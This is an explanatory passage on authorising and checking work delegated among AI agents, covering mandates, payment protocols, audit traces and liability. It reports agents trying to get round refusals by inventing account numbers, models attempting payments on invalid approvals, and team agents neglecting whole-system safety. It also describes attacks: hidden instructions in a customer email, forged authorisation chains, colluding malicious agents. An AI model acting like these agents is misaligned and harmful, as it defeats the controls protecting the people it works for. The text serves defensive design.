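The refund example needs two mandates, one from the retailer to A and one from A to B.

| | Retailer's mandate to A | A's mandate to B |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by | Retailer | A |
| Usable by | Holder of A's key | Holder of B's key |
| Permitted action | Refunds for returned goods | Refunds for returned goods |
| Limit per refund | $200 | $50 |
| Expiry | End of the month | End of the day |

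B sends its request to the retailer's payment system with both mandates attached. The request names the customer, the order and the amount, contains a one-time number, and carries B's signature. The payment system then makes four checks:

1. The retailer signed A's mandate, and A signed B's.
2. The key named in B's mandate signed the request. A thief who copies the mandate but not the key cannot use it.
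3. Both mandates are still in force, and nobody has used the one-time number before. Otherwise B, or anyone who intercepted the request, could collect the same refund twice.
4. The request is within the limits of every mandate in the chain.

The last check enforces the rule that each further delegation may only narrow a permission. If *S*₁, *S*₂, …, *S*ₙ are the sets of actions that the successive mandates allow, the payment system accepts a request *q* only if

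$$q \in S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \dots \cap S_n$$

The $120 refund is within A's $200 limit but exceeds B's $50 limit, so the payment system rejects it. Even if A had mistakenly given B a $500 limit, B couldn't have obtained more than $200.

Limits on single refunds are easy to evade. B could split the $120 into three refunds of $40, so the mandate also needs a limit per order or per day. Giving each worker a smaller limit than A's doesn't cap their combined spending. If the retailer allows A $1,000 a day and A gives 30 workers $50 each, together they can spend $1,500. The payment system has to keep a running total for A as well as for each worker.

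### The confused deputy

After the rejection, B could send the same request to A. A's own mandate allows it to approve $120, which is fine if A looks into the case first. But if A automatically forwards B's requests under its own name, the payment system receives a valid request from A and pays, so B's limit has no effect.

The *confused-deputy problem* occurs when a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy described the standard example in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to the directory that held a computer's billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to write debugging output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the file.

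The usual remedy is to keep each request tied to the authority of whoever made it. A would forward B's request with B's mandate, and the payment system would apply the $50 limit. To approve the refund on its own authority, A would have to issue its own request.

Language models make the problem worse because they can mistake text they read for instructions. A customer's email could contain a hidden instruction to refund $45 to a stranger's account. If B obeys, the request has the right signatures and is under $50. A narrow mandate limits the loss but does not prevent it. The payment system could catch this refund if the mandate also required refunds to go to the original card.

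### An experiment with authority across A2A hand-offs

Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, tested checks of this kind on a fictional medical insurance claim. A client program starts the claim, a patient's agent passes it to a hospital's agent, and the hospital's agent passes it to an insurer's agent. The insurer's agent has to check both the caller and the original authorisation, because the request comes from the hospital's agent but the authority for the claim comes from the patient's side.

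The researchers built four configurations, each of which adds something to the one before.

| | What it adds | Attacks it stopped | Median checking time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing (plain A2A) | None tested | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| C1 | A signed description of the direct caller | None on its own | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
| C2 | A protected record of the original authorisation and the agents it passed through | Changed amount, beneficiary, coverage, treatment or action; an unauthorised agent in the chain; a different destination; a reused or expired authorisation | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
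| C3 | A signature on every request | A false sender; changed text, caller description or authorisation record; a repeated request | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

In the full configuration, C3, the insurer's agent checks a claim in this order:

1. *The request.* It checks the sender, the age of the request, the hashes of its contents and the signature, and that the request's one-time number is new.
2. *The caller.* It checks that the signed description matches the sender.
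3. *The authorisation.* It checks that the record is intact, current and unused, that it matches the claim, and that the chain of agents is the expected one.
4. *The claim itself.* It applies the insurer's own rules. Only now does it mark the authorisation as used, so a faulty request cannot use it up.

If any check fails, the claim stops before the agent acts on it. The request and the authorisation need separate one-time numbers; otherwise, the hospital could reuse an old authorisation in a new, properly signed request.

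The checks stopped 14 of 15 attacks. In the one that succeeded, the researchers altered what the patient's agent had passed to the hospital's agent by adding permission to approve reimbursements. The verifier accepted the change because it compared the agents' names and order but not their permissions. The test covered one component, and an outsider would have needed a secret key to carry out the attack.

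A separate experiment exposed a more serious weakness. C2 protects the authorisation record with an *HMAC*, a hash that depends on a secret key. Anyone who can check an HMAC can also create one. The hospital's agent, which had the key, changed the maximum amount from €120 to €9,000, recomputed the hashes and signed a new request with its own legitimate key. The claim passed every check. So the result of 14 out of 15 applies only if all the agents with the secret key are honest, which a delegator in another company can't assume.

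With ordinary digital signatures, the hospital's agent could have checked the record without being able to forge it. *Macaroons*, a type of credential from 2014, solve the problem with HMACs. In the refund example, the retailer would keep the secret key *K* and give A a mandate *m* with the value *t*₀. A would add the condition *c*, "at most $50", and compute *t*₁:

$$t_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}_K(m), \qquad t_1 = \mathrm{HMAC}_{t_0}(c)$$

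A passes *m*, *c* and *t*₁ to B but keeps *t*₀. B cannot compute *t*₀ from *t*₁, so it cannot remove the condition, though it can add a stricter one for C. The payment system, which has *K*, recomputes the values and requires every condition to hold.

Donno and colleagues tested only a fixed chain that all the agents knew in advance, and they did not test withdrawn permissions. The verifier also kept its list of used numbers in temporary memory, so after a restart an old authorisation could be used again until it expired. The researchers repeated five of the attacks 100 times each and stopped all 500 attempts, but repeating the same attacks doesn't show whether new ones would be stopped.

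### What existing systems provide

Many popular tools for building agents don't enforce such limits at all. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, start from the assumption that an attacker may completely control an agent's language model. They argue that the agent should still be unable to exceed the authority it received. From this they derive eight requirements:

- every permission traces back to a person;
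- each delegation only narrows it;
- a credential works only for the agent it was issued to;
- credentials expire soon;
- keys change regularly;
- withdrawals take effect quickly;
- records reveal tampering;
- software outside the model makes every decision about access.

Three of the four systems they examined, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, meet none of these requirements by default. Developers can add the missing checks, and none of the three is presented as an authorisation system. The fourth, MCP, issues short-lived credentials and partly meets several other requirements, but it does not narrow permissions from one agent to the next. The details for MCP are uncertain because the paper's two tables differ on three of the eight requirements. Dantuluri and Sundi ran only LangGraph and judged the others from their code or specification.

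The paper also compares nine standards and credential formats. None met all eight requirements, and no standard explains how to combine them for delegation between agents. Deployed systems may be worse than the specifications suggest. The paper cites a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which more than 40% offered tools without any authentication. The survey's researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, a common system for granting access, and found a flaw in every one.

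Dantuluri and Sundi then built a *broker*, a program of about 160 lines that stands between agents and their tools. Each time one agent delegates to another, the broker issues the receiving agent a new, narrower credential, and it checks every tool call. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised agent could perform 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one credential. Each check took 2.6 millionths of a second.

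The design is sound, but these figures are weaker evidence than they look. The 1.5 is the average size of the tasks the simulation assigned, and the agents with a shared credential could do everything because the simulation contained no other limits. The broker rejected all 200,000 forged credentials, as any correct use of an HMAC would. No test included a live model. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a similar product, and they have not released their code.

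The paper reports that the broker blocks confused-deputy attacks, but this can only be true of attacks that need an action outside the agent's task. If an attacker persuades B to make a $45 refund that its credential allows, the broker will let the refund through.

### Who may speak, who may authorise and who may act

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes delivering an approval from having the authority to give it, and requesting a payment from being able to make it. In the paper's example, an agent forwards a message that a $100 expense has been approved. The expense is authorised only if the right people, such as two of three managers, have signed the message. Even then, no money moves until another agent requests the payment and the payment tool accepts the signatures.

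The researchers gave four models requests with invalid approvals and recorded what each model asked the tool to do and what the tool did. Llama 4 Maverick requested the payment or other protected action in 54.2% of trials, Nemotron 3 Super in 52.1%, GPT-5.4 in 0.8%, and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. The tool carried out none of these requests because ordinary code checked the approvals, so this result doesn't show good judgement by the models. A test that counted only completed payments would have missed how often Llama 4 Maverick and Nemotron 3 Super tried.

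The tool fails if the wrong people sign. Zhu and colleagues define the *authority cut* as the smallest number of signers an attacker must control to produce a valid approval for a false claim. The cut is one if a single signature is enough and two if the rule requires two of three. In a test with Llama, false claims went through every time the attacker controlled enough signers to meet the cut, and never when it controlled fewer. The number is meaningful only if the signers are independent. If one company holds two of the three keys, an attacker can satisfy the two-of-three rule by breaking into that company alone.

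Showing a model that an approval is authentic may also make it less careful. In one experiment, signed delegation made Claude and Nemotron 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to act on false claims. The increase for true claims was similar, so the signature made the models more willing to act but no better at telling true from false. In a different experiment with identity information alone, Nemotron became much less likely to act. Because the effect is unpredictable, code should check authority, and somebody should check the claim separately.

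### Payment mandates

The most detailed mandates now in development are for shopping. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. The FIDO Alliance says Google has since donated the protocol to the alliance and released version 0.2, which covers purchases made while the user is absent.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample mandate for one pair of limited-edition sneakers, from one shop, for at most $200 within one hour. Such a purchase takes five steps:

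1. *Consent.* The agent drafts an *open mandate* with the user's conditions. A screen that runs on ordinary code, without a language model, shows it to the user and signs it once the user agrees. The mandate names the agent's public key.
2. *Offer.* The shop prepares the order and signs it.
3. *Commitment.* The agent signs two *closed mandates*, one for the order and one for the payment. Hashes tie them to the shop's offer and to the user's conditions.
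4. *Checks.* The company that holds the user's payment details checks the payment mandate, and the shop checks the order mandate. Each must refuse if it finds a condition it does not recognise.
5. *Receipts.* The shop and its payment processor return signed receipts.

The protocol treats every language model as a potential attacker. If hidden text on a web page tricks the agent, the agent may choose a bad product, but it cannot exceed the signed conditions. Protection against double spending is weaker. The agent's software must not commit to a second purchase under the same open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected. Payment companies are allowed, but not required, to refuse overlapping purchases. A careful payment company would keep its own record rather than rely on the agent's.

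Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), still a draft, uses three layers of signatures. A card provider gives the user a credential that lasts about a year. The user signs conditions for the agent with this credential, and the conditions are valid for between 24 hours and 30 days. The agent then signs the final purchase with a signature that is valid for about five minutes. Software enforces the amount, the payee and the merchant, while the product's name, brand, colour and size are only informational.

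With either system, the parties can prove afterwards what the user approved, what the agent ordered and that the price was within the limit, but not that the sneakers arrived, were genuine or were in good condition. AP2's receipts record the status of the order and the payment, but have no field for delivery. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* and Mastercard both leave dispute handling to others.

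The conditions may also miss circumstances outside the purchase. Borthwick and Msebenzi (2026) point out in *Verifiable Intent*, a proposed extension of Mastercard's format, that the existing conditions cover the transaction but not, for example, whether the venue is open.

The current version of AP2 does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, though its designers consider it possible. A could prove to a shop that the retailer had authorised a purchase, but if A handed the purchase to B, the two companies would have to agree on their own rules.

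### Stated limits and actual intentions

One of Mastercard's examples is a request for a tennis racket and some balls for under $300 from a particular shop. An agent that buys a child's racket for an adult could still meet the price and shop conditions. AP2 can restrict a purchase to a list of product numbers, which would catch this mistake if the list is right. But the agent drafts the list. If it misunderstood the request, the list will be wrong too, and the only protection is that the user may notice before agreeing to the mandate.

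Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that signatures will never close this gap. Anyone can check afterwards whether a purchase stayed under $300, but there is no such test for whether it matched what the user meant, because nobody can observe what the user had in mind. Later feedback is a poor substitute, since people judge a decision partly by how it turned out. Bhatia and Neuman therefore consider the name "Verifiable Intent" misleading, although they accept that its cryptography is sound and is not presented as enforcing open-ended instructions.

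This seems right for borderline cases but too pessimistic for obvious ones. An adult who receives a child's racket knows at once that something went wrong, and a record of complaints about such mistakes would reveal a careless agent. The retailer can also write part of its intention into the mandate as a limit, for example by requiring a return record from the warehouse so that refunds go only to customers who returned something. Each added condition catches some unwanted actions, but nobody can list every unwanted action in advance.

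Bhatia and Neuman recommend reporting separately whether an action follows the rules, as a yes or no, and how likely it is to fit the user's intention, as an estimate presented as uncertain. The minimum acceptable estimate should be higher for actions that are harder to undo. Nobody knows exactly where to set this threshold, because no reliable record of true intentions exists to calibrate it against. Asking the user about every doubtful case does not solve the problem, because people who see too many warnings start to approve them without reading them.

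The estimate also loses its value when A passes it to B. Suppose A tells B that it is 95% sure the retailer wants a certain refund. B doesn't have the conversation on which A based that estimate. B could accept the estimate blindly or try to judge for itself without the facts. A could instead send the conversation, but that would reveal private information. Bhatia and Neuman conclude that an estimate sent without its supporting data is worse than none if the receiver believes it, and that B should not act on an estimate it cannot assess. They suspect that no method can transfer such confidence without the supporting data, but they have not proved this.

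### Principals with conflicting interests

A and B work for different companies, and each may have valid instructions that the other's principal would reject. For example, B's company may tell B to keep copies of customer data to improve its service, but the company has no authority over the retailer's data. For each action, the verifier should therefore identify whose money, data or rights are involved and require that party's permission. If an action affects both companies, both should sign, which raises the authority cut to two.

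Checking mandates does not detect favouritism. B might give the currency conversion to C because C pays B's company a commission, even though another worker would be cheaper or more accurate. Every signature is still valid as long as the retailer allowed sub-delegation and the price is within the limit. The retailer could require B to disclose such payments, but B could sign a false disclosure.

Refusing an excessive demand can also harm the principal. In Bhatia and Neuman's main example, a user's agent pays a deposit to reserve an apartment and then sends the application documents to a letting agency's agent. The agency's agent demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification, which the user never agreed to share. A security monitor stops the process, which protects the user's data but leaves the application incomplete, and the user loses the deposit. A person could have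 negotiated, or decided that the apartment was worth the loss of privacy. Bhatia and Neuman argue that if stopping would cause an irreversible loss, the system should first explain the choice to the user in a short summary rather than a technical log. The system could withhold the documents while it waits for an answer, but the user may be asleep when the question arrives.

### Permissions withdrawn midway

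A principal may also withdraw permission while the work is under way. For example, the retailer might revoke B's permission to issue refunds after discovering that B's company has had a security breach. But a verifier that checks only signatures and expiry dates would still accept the old mandate. If a user withdrew a 30-day permission on the second day, the verifier would keep accepting it for another 28 days.

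One of the two main remedies is a short expiry time, which limits the exposure. AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish its task. The other is for the verifier to ask a central service before every action whether the mandate is still in force. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker does this, and when it cancels a credential it also cancels those issued further down the chain. Such a service is effective only if every agent's actions pass through it, and work stops when it is unavailable. A could combine the two remedies by using short-lived mandates for small refunds and a fresh check for large ones.

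A then has to decide what to do with work that B has already done. Suppose B had completed 60 of 80 refunds when the retailer withdrew its permission. B was authorised to make those 60, though A may want to check them again because of the breach. Any refund made afterwards is unauthorised, even if the customer was owed the money. To tell which refunds came before the withdrawal, A needs times from the payment system or from a signing service like the one in PCM, because B could backdate its own records.

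Some actions can be reversed. Database designers have long used *sagas*, which pair each step of a process with an action that undoes it if a later step fails. Bhatia and Neuman propose writing the undo action into the mandate, so that an agent in another company knows how to cancel a pending charge or release reserved money. An undo action cannot recover a forfeited deposit or make someone forget an email they have read. They also warn that easy reversals may tempt developers to let agents guess more often, so each reversal should count against the reputation of the agent that caused it. The temptation is plausible, but nobody has measured it in systems where agents delegate to one another.

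## Checking work that passed through several agents

B gave the currency conversion to C, so the list that A receives contains amounts from a third company's agent. For this task, A can ignore C and recompute every conversion from the published rates. But if B had asked C to estimate the value of damaged goods, A would have reason to check how C reached its figures and no easy way to do so.

Tomašev and colleagues give several reasons why A may be unable to monitor C directly. A has a contract with B, and B has one with C, but A has none with C, so C doesn't have to give A access or an explanation. B may not want A to know who its supplier is. B and C may also use different monitoring software, or have agreed on less monitoring than A would like.

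### When B vouches for C

Tomašev and colleagues propose a recursive solution. B checks C's work and sends A a signed report on it. In their example, B reports that C completed its subtask with a quality score of 0.87 and used five hours of GPU time. If C hires a further agent, C checks that agent in the same way and reports to B. A then checks B's own share of the work. A also checks B's checking of C, using the signed statements that B passes on from further down the chain instead of inspecting C.

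To rely on B's report, A has to believe four things about B:

- B examined C's work instead of repeating C's own assessment.
- B can tell good work of this kind from bad. An agent may do a job well and still be a poor judge of others, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest that such an agent consult an outside verifier before it sub-delegates.
- B's criteria match A's. A score of 0.87 means nothing unless A knows what B measured and which score B would have refused.
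- B would report a failure, although rejecting C's work delays B's own delivery and payment.

Tomašev and colleagues propose having a trusted third party certify B's monitoring. A certificate could show that B is able to check C's work, but one issued in January doesn't show that B ran its checks in June. A learns more if B has to forward C's unaltered result and the evidence for it, with C's name removed if necessary. A can then repeat a random sample of B's checks. If B approved 200 valuations and A rechecks 20 and finds three bad ones, that is evidence of flaws in B's checking as well as in C's work.

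### Errors in a five-step chain

Suppose a task passes through five agents, each of which does one step. Each step goes wrong 20% of the time, and one wrong step spoils the result. Without any checks, only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the results are right.

Now add a verifier that accepts 49.4% of bad work and rejects 6.6% of good work, the average rates that Kim and colleagues measured in TeamBench. If it checks every step before the next one begins, the share of accepted steps that are bad is

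$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.494}{0.2 \times 0.494 + 0.8 \times 0.934} \approx 0.117$$

and the probability that a chain of five accepted steps contains an error is 1 − (1 − 0.117)⁵, or about 46%. If the verifier checks only the finished result, the share of accepted results that contain an error is

$$\frac{0.672 \times 0.494}{0.672 \times 0.494 + 0.328 \times 0.934} \approx 0.52$$

The table repeats the calculation for a verifier that accepts only 5% of bad work and rejects as much good work as before.

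| False-accept rate | No check | One check at the end | A check at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.4% | 67% | 52% | 46% |
| 5% | 67% | 10% | 6% |

Five checks by the poor verifier are hardly better than one, and a single check by the good verifier is far better than either. Checking every step does save work, because the agents redo only the step that failed. With the good verifier, an accepted result takes 6.6 steps of work on average when they check every step, compared with 14.7 when they restart the whole chain after each rejection.

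These figures assume that errors and verdicts are independent from step to step, that redone work is no better than the first attempt, and that the verifier is as accurate on a single step as on a finished result. They also assume that no later agent repairs an earlier mistake. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that a later agent may hide an earlier error, pass it on or turn it into a different one.

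Correlation can change the result in either direction. If the steps tend to fail together, perhaps because all five agents misread the same ambiguous instruction, fewer chains contain an error. In the extreme case, 20% of chains contain an error before any check, instead of 67%. Correlated verdicts from the verifier make the result worse. Suppose the verifier accepts every bad step in 49.4% of chains and none in the others, because some tasks are too hard for it to check. Its average false-accept rate is unchanged, but now 53% of the accepted chains contain an error, so checking every step is no better than checking once at the end. This is a real risk if the same model checks every step.

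Adding agents does not remove an error they share. If three copies of the last agent all receive the same wrong exchange rate, a vote among them will not correct it. Tunctürk and colleagues also tested a majority vote among three models that extracted hazard statements from official web pages about chemicals. On substances with more than one statement, the best model failed in none of 70 runs, the middle one in 7 of 69 and the worst in 30 of 70. The vote failed in 1 of 70, so it protected against the worst model but did not beat the best. The sample had only nine substances. The program that counts the votes can also fail, and adding agents cannot make the system more reliable than that program.

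*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for controlling what agents may do in markets, rates a chain by its weakest member. This is a reasonable way to limit permissions, since it stops an agent from lending its privileges to a less qualified one, but it would greatly overstate the chain's reliability. A chain of five agents that are each right 80% of the time would be rated 80%, although it would be right only 33% of the time.

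### Correct parts and a wrong whole

The result can be wrong even if every step is right. Suppose C converts each foreign invoice at the exchange rate for the invoice date, as B asked, while B values the deliveries at the rate for the delivery date. C's conversions and B's comparisons are both correct, but if the rate changed between the two dates, the list may show an overcharge that never happened or miss a real one. A verifier that checked the conversions and the comparisons separately would find nothing wrong.

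*Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of 262 papers on validating AI agents, describes studies in which individually competent agents blocked one another, kept switching between decisions, or did worse together. It concludes that nobody can infer such failures from the agents' individual scores.

Proving that a group of agents behaves correctly is also much harder than proving it for one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, explains that the verifier has to consider the joint behaviour of all the agents. If each of five agents can be in 100 different states, there are 10 billion combinations. With the standard methods, computers can check a single agent efficiently, but nobody knows an efficient general method for checking several. Determining what several agents could bring about together is harder still. No algorithm can do this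 in every case if the agents remember the past but cannot see each other's internal state, which is the situation of agents from different companies. Only two of the surveyed studies verified systems with several agents, and both treated the agents as a single combined process.

One way around this is an *assume-guarantee contract*, which specifies what an agent assumes about its input and what it guarantees about its output if that assumption holds. C might guarantee dollar amounts at the rate for the invoice date, while B assumes the rate for the delivery date. Anyone who compares the two contracts can see the mismatch before the work starts. If C's guarantee implies B's assumption and both agents keep their contracts, then B's guarantee holds for the combined work. Nobody has to examine every combination of states.

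Engineers have long used such contracts for conventional software. Dantas and colleagues consider applying them to language models an open problem, because a model's output varies from run to run. A can still check whether a particular result meets its guarantee, but the contracts cover only the assumptions somebody thought to write down.

Approving or blocking each action separately has a similar weakness. Dantas and colleagues cite a study of agents carrying out transactions in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of forbidden actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both correctly and within the rules, because they responded to refusals by inventing account numbers and trying again. Nobody has replicated these figures.

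### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Somebody therefore has to check the combined result, and teams of agents often fail to do so. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating just 27 patients at $4,000 each while discharging the rest at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how much of each goal to sacrifice.

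The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 each for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and at most about 5 for the other two. A model with a small gap on one task can have a large gap on another. When the task was to build a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17.

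To find the cause, the researchers had a model read the transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it missed patients, and tried to fix it. All three happened less often in Mythos Preview's teams than with a single agent. Agents tended to stay within their assigned part even when they saw a problem elsewhere. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*, after experiments in which people were less likely to help in an emergency when others were present. Across the five models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team on the sepsis task, but only 4 points higher after adjusting for these three behaviours. This fits the explanation well but does not prove it. On the news task, the same analysis gave a consistent result for only one model.

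The researchers tried several remedies:

| Remedy | Effect |
|---|---|
| Safety document and safety lead together | Most reliable on both programming tasks |
| One programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file | Helped, but not on every model |
| Safety document that the manager writes before dividing the task | Modest and inconsistent |
| Group chat | Partial improvement on the sepsis task for two models |
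| Review by other programmers, special reviewers or the manager | Unreliable, even with instructions to consider the whole system |
| Telling every agent that it is responsible for safety | Did not close the gap on the sepsis task |
| Telling agents to report concerns to the manager | Did not close the gap on the sepsis task |

The failure of mutual review is evidence against the recursive scheme. B can check all of C's conversions without checking whether they suit the comparison. One agent should be explicitly responsible for checking the complete list against the original documents, with the authority to correct any part of it. When the agents belong to different companies, hardly anyone has that authority over all of them, so the job remains with A.

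The study covered only Claude models, in teams that shared their files and worked towards the same goal. It measured how agents weighed safety against cost, rather than whether they made plain mistakes. Agents from separate companies see less of each other's work, so they may well miss more problems, but the study did not test this.

### Who released the output, and who ordered it

When a bad result gets through, A needs to know where the error came from, and every company in the chain has an interest in blaming another. In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Liu and Yu (2026) propose evidence of which company released a particular output and whether the company above it in the chain authorised the hand-off.

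The software that runs the agent hashes each output as it leaves and signs a record so that others can establish who released it. The record contains the hash, the company's name, an expiry time, a one-time number and the agent's position in the chain. The language model has no access to the signing key. If C's conversions turn out to be wrong, a matching hash shows that C's company released that exact file, even if an attacker tricked C into producing it.

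Linking the records is harder. In the simplest design, C's record includes a hash of B's record, and only C's company signs C's record. Removing or changing a record in the middle of the chain would then break the link to the next one. But a thief who steals the signing key of C's company can create a new record that names B's record as its origin, making it look as if B ordered work that it never ordered. The thief needs only the key, because B's record is not secret.

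Liu and Yu therefore require both companies to sign the same statement for each link. The statement contains the hash of B's record and every detail of C's record. A thief with only C's key cannot supply B's signature, so the verifier rejects the link. The protection fails if the thief has both keys or if both companies lie. B's signature confirms only that B authorised the link, not that it checked C's work.

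The second signature adds little time. Checking the links of a chain five levels deep took 0.5 milliseconds with two signatures per link and 0.02 with one. In a live test over A2A and MCP with a language model, a task averaged 813 milliseconds with two-signature evidence, 826 with one-signature evidence and 771 with none. The one-signature version took longer than the two-signature version despite doing less work, so differences of this size are probably mostly noise. On three Amazon servers, creating the evidence took 3.7 milliseconds and checking it took 5.0, excluding encrypted connections and the model. A greater practical burden may be that B's signing service has to be online for every hand-off, which fails without its signature.

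The design relies on a list of approved companies and their keys. Liu and Yu ran all the agents themselves, so their tests don't show how well separate companies would maintain that list.

### A signed trace of the whole task

*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol called the Verified Execution Trace, which also records what each agent did and passed on. It is for systems without a manager, in which each agent does the part it can and sends the rest to another agent, until the last one returns the result to the user. The user signs the task, a deadline and a list of permitted agents. Each agent then adds a signed message with its result, the remaining work and a hash of the previous message. These messages form the trace, which travels with the task.

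Before an agent starts work on a task, it makes five checks:

1. The signature on the latest message is valid. The agent can also check every earlier signature and hash, which Laws and colleagues recommend because it takes almost no time compared with running the models.
2. The sender and receiver are the ones named in the message, and both are on the user's list.
3. The task number, the deadline and the list are the ones that the user signed.
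4. The deadline has not passed, and the times and step numbers are in order.
5. The agent has not already accepted this step of this task.

Afterwards, an auditor can repeat the checks on the complete trace. It also confirms that each message's receiver sent the next one, and that the last message went to the user. If it finds two different messages for the same step signed by the same agent, that agent must have cheated. A language model then reads a summary of every step and looks for an agent that followed the protocol but harmed the task, for example by passing on a false intermediate result.

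When the auditor cannot tell which of two agents is at fault, it blames the pair. For example, if one agent rejects a message because of an invalid signature, either the sender sent a bad message or the receiver is lying, and nobody else saw the exchange. If a task stalls, the auditor blames the last agent known to have sent it on and the agent that should have received it. Over many tasks, a dishonest agent should appear in more of these pairs than an honest one.

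Laws and colleagues tested the protocol on teams of four agents, one of which was malicious. They tried 13 kinds of attack meant to produce wrong answers, waste time and money, or obtain other agents' private information. On average, the auditor's accusation included the malicious agent 98% of the time. Average precision was 83%, where an accusation scores 100% if it names only the malicious agent and 50% if it also names one other. The auditor did worst when an agent passed on a false intermediate result, finding the culprit 83% of the time. This is probably the attack A most needs to guard against in the invoice case.

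The 98% figure doesn't measure how often the auditor would notice an attack without being told there was one. The auditor's instructions stated that exactly one agent was malicious and that it had to name one even if none looked suspicious. If the failure came from an honest mistake, the auditor would accuse an innocent agent. The user also has to suspect a problem before calling the auditor.

The protocol also assumes that malicious agents do not collude. If two of them are neighbours in the chain and the second lets the task stall, both can hide the hand-off between them when the auditor asks for records. The blame then falls on the first and on the honest agent before it, while the second escapes. A company that runs several agents under different names could easily make them collude. The protocol also conflicts with B's wish to hide its supplier, because every agent can see who worked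 on the task before it and what they produced.

### Liability along the chain

Suppose C used the wrong exchange rates, the retailer accused a supplier unfairly, and the dispute cost the retailer $10,000. Tomašev and colleagues propose that liability follow the contracts. The retailer would claim the money from B's company, which could not excuse itself by blaming C but could then claim the money from C's company. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* likewise makes a delegator liable for violations by the agent it delegates to. Such a rule gives B a reason to check C properly, even if A doesn't know who C is. *RAILS* would treat each sub-delegation as a new obligation that both agents sign, so that a later investigator can trace the fault down the chain. B's reputation would then depend on its choice of C as well as on its own work. None of these proposals describes existing law.

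A chain of contracts fails when one of the parties cannot pay. If C's company had limited its liability to $1,000, B's company would have to cover the other $9,000. If B's company were bankrupt, the retailer would have no contract that let it claim from C's company. The supplier, whom the retailer wrongly accused, has no contract with either company.

*Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis of AI agents, suggests that responsibility should instead fall on whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. An agent's provider would be responsible for actions outside the agent's permissions and for missing logs, and its user would be responsible for fraudulent instructions. Under this principle, C's company would be responsible if C looked up the wrong rates. Responsibility is less clear if B and C used different dates and each did what it had agreed to. B's company is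 the best candidate, since B wrote C's instructions and was the only one that saw both halves of the work.

Sometimes no single agent is fully responsible. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) compares this to company law, which holds the firm liable instead of its individual employees. The comparison works well if one company runs all the agents. Agents from different companies do not form a firm, so a law would have to define the group and decide who pays on its behalf.

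*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that no sanction reaches an AI agent, so any legal claim must ultimately be against a person or a company. The paper also warns that agents can create further agents without registering them or recording the legal authority under which they act. Someone harmed at the end of a long chain of agents may therefore be unable to find out whom to sue.

For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues suggest *liability firebreaks*. These are points, fixed in advance, where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask a human principal for renewed authority. In practice, the agent's company is the one that accepts the liability. Asking the principal protects them only if they can judge what they are approving. Otherwise they become what Tomašev and colleagues, borrowing a term from earlier research, call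 a "moral crumple zone", a human who has no real control and is there to take the blame.

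## How often to check, and who bears the loss

Liability rules determine who pays after a bad result has done damage. The delegating agent can prevent some of that damage by checking results before using them, but each check costs money, and many of the results are fine anyway.

### When a check is worth its cost

A should check a result if the loss it expects to avoid exceeds the cost of the check plus the expected cost of rejecting good work by mistake:

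$$q\,(1-a)\,H > c + (1-q)\,r\,w$$

Here *q* is the probability that the result is bad, and *a* and *r* are the verifier's false-accept and false-reject rates. *H* is what A saves by catching a bad result, minus the cost of a replacement. *c* is the cost of the check, and *w* is the cost of rejecting a good result, such as paying for the same work twice.

Suppose catching a bad invoice list saves $500, a check costs $5, and wrongly rejecting a good list costs $40. The verifier accepts 20% of bad lists and rejects 10% of good ones. If 10% of B's lists are bad, a check avoids an expected loss of $40 and costs $8.60 in all, so it is worthwhile. If only 1% are bad, it avoids $4 and costs $8.96. A check breaks even when about 2.2% of lists are bad. A can estimate the share of bad lists only from earlier checks, so it should keep checking a few lists even from a reliable worker, or it will not notice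 when the worker gets worse.

Checking may not be worthwhile if mistakes can be reversed cheaply. If the retailer can withdraw a wrong accusation for $20, then *H* falls to $20, and checking lists of which 10% are bad avoids an average loss of only $1.60 per list. But the retailer can withdraw an accusation only if somebody notices the mistake. If half of the bad lists go unnoticed and cost the full $500, the average loss per bad list is $260, and checking is worthwhile again. With these figures, A can skip the check only if it would notice at least 82% of the bad lists in time.

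A has to check payments and deletions before they take effect. If B has sent $120 to a stranger's account or deleted the only copy of the delivery records, a later check reveals the mistake but does not undo it. A can also make these actions reversible for a while by holding payments for a day or moving deleted files to a folder it can restore them from.

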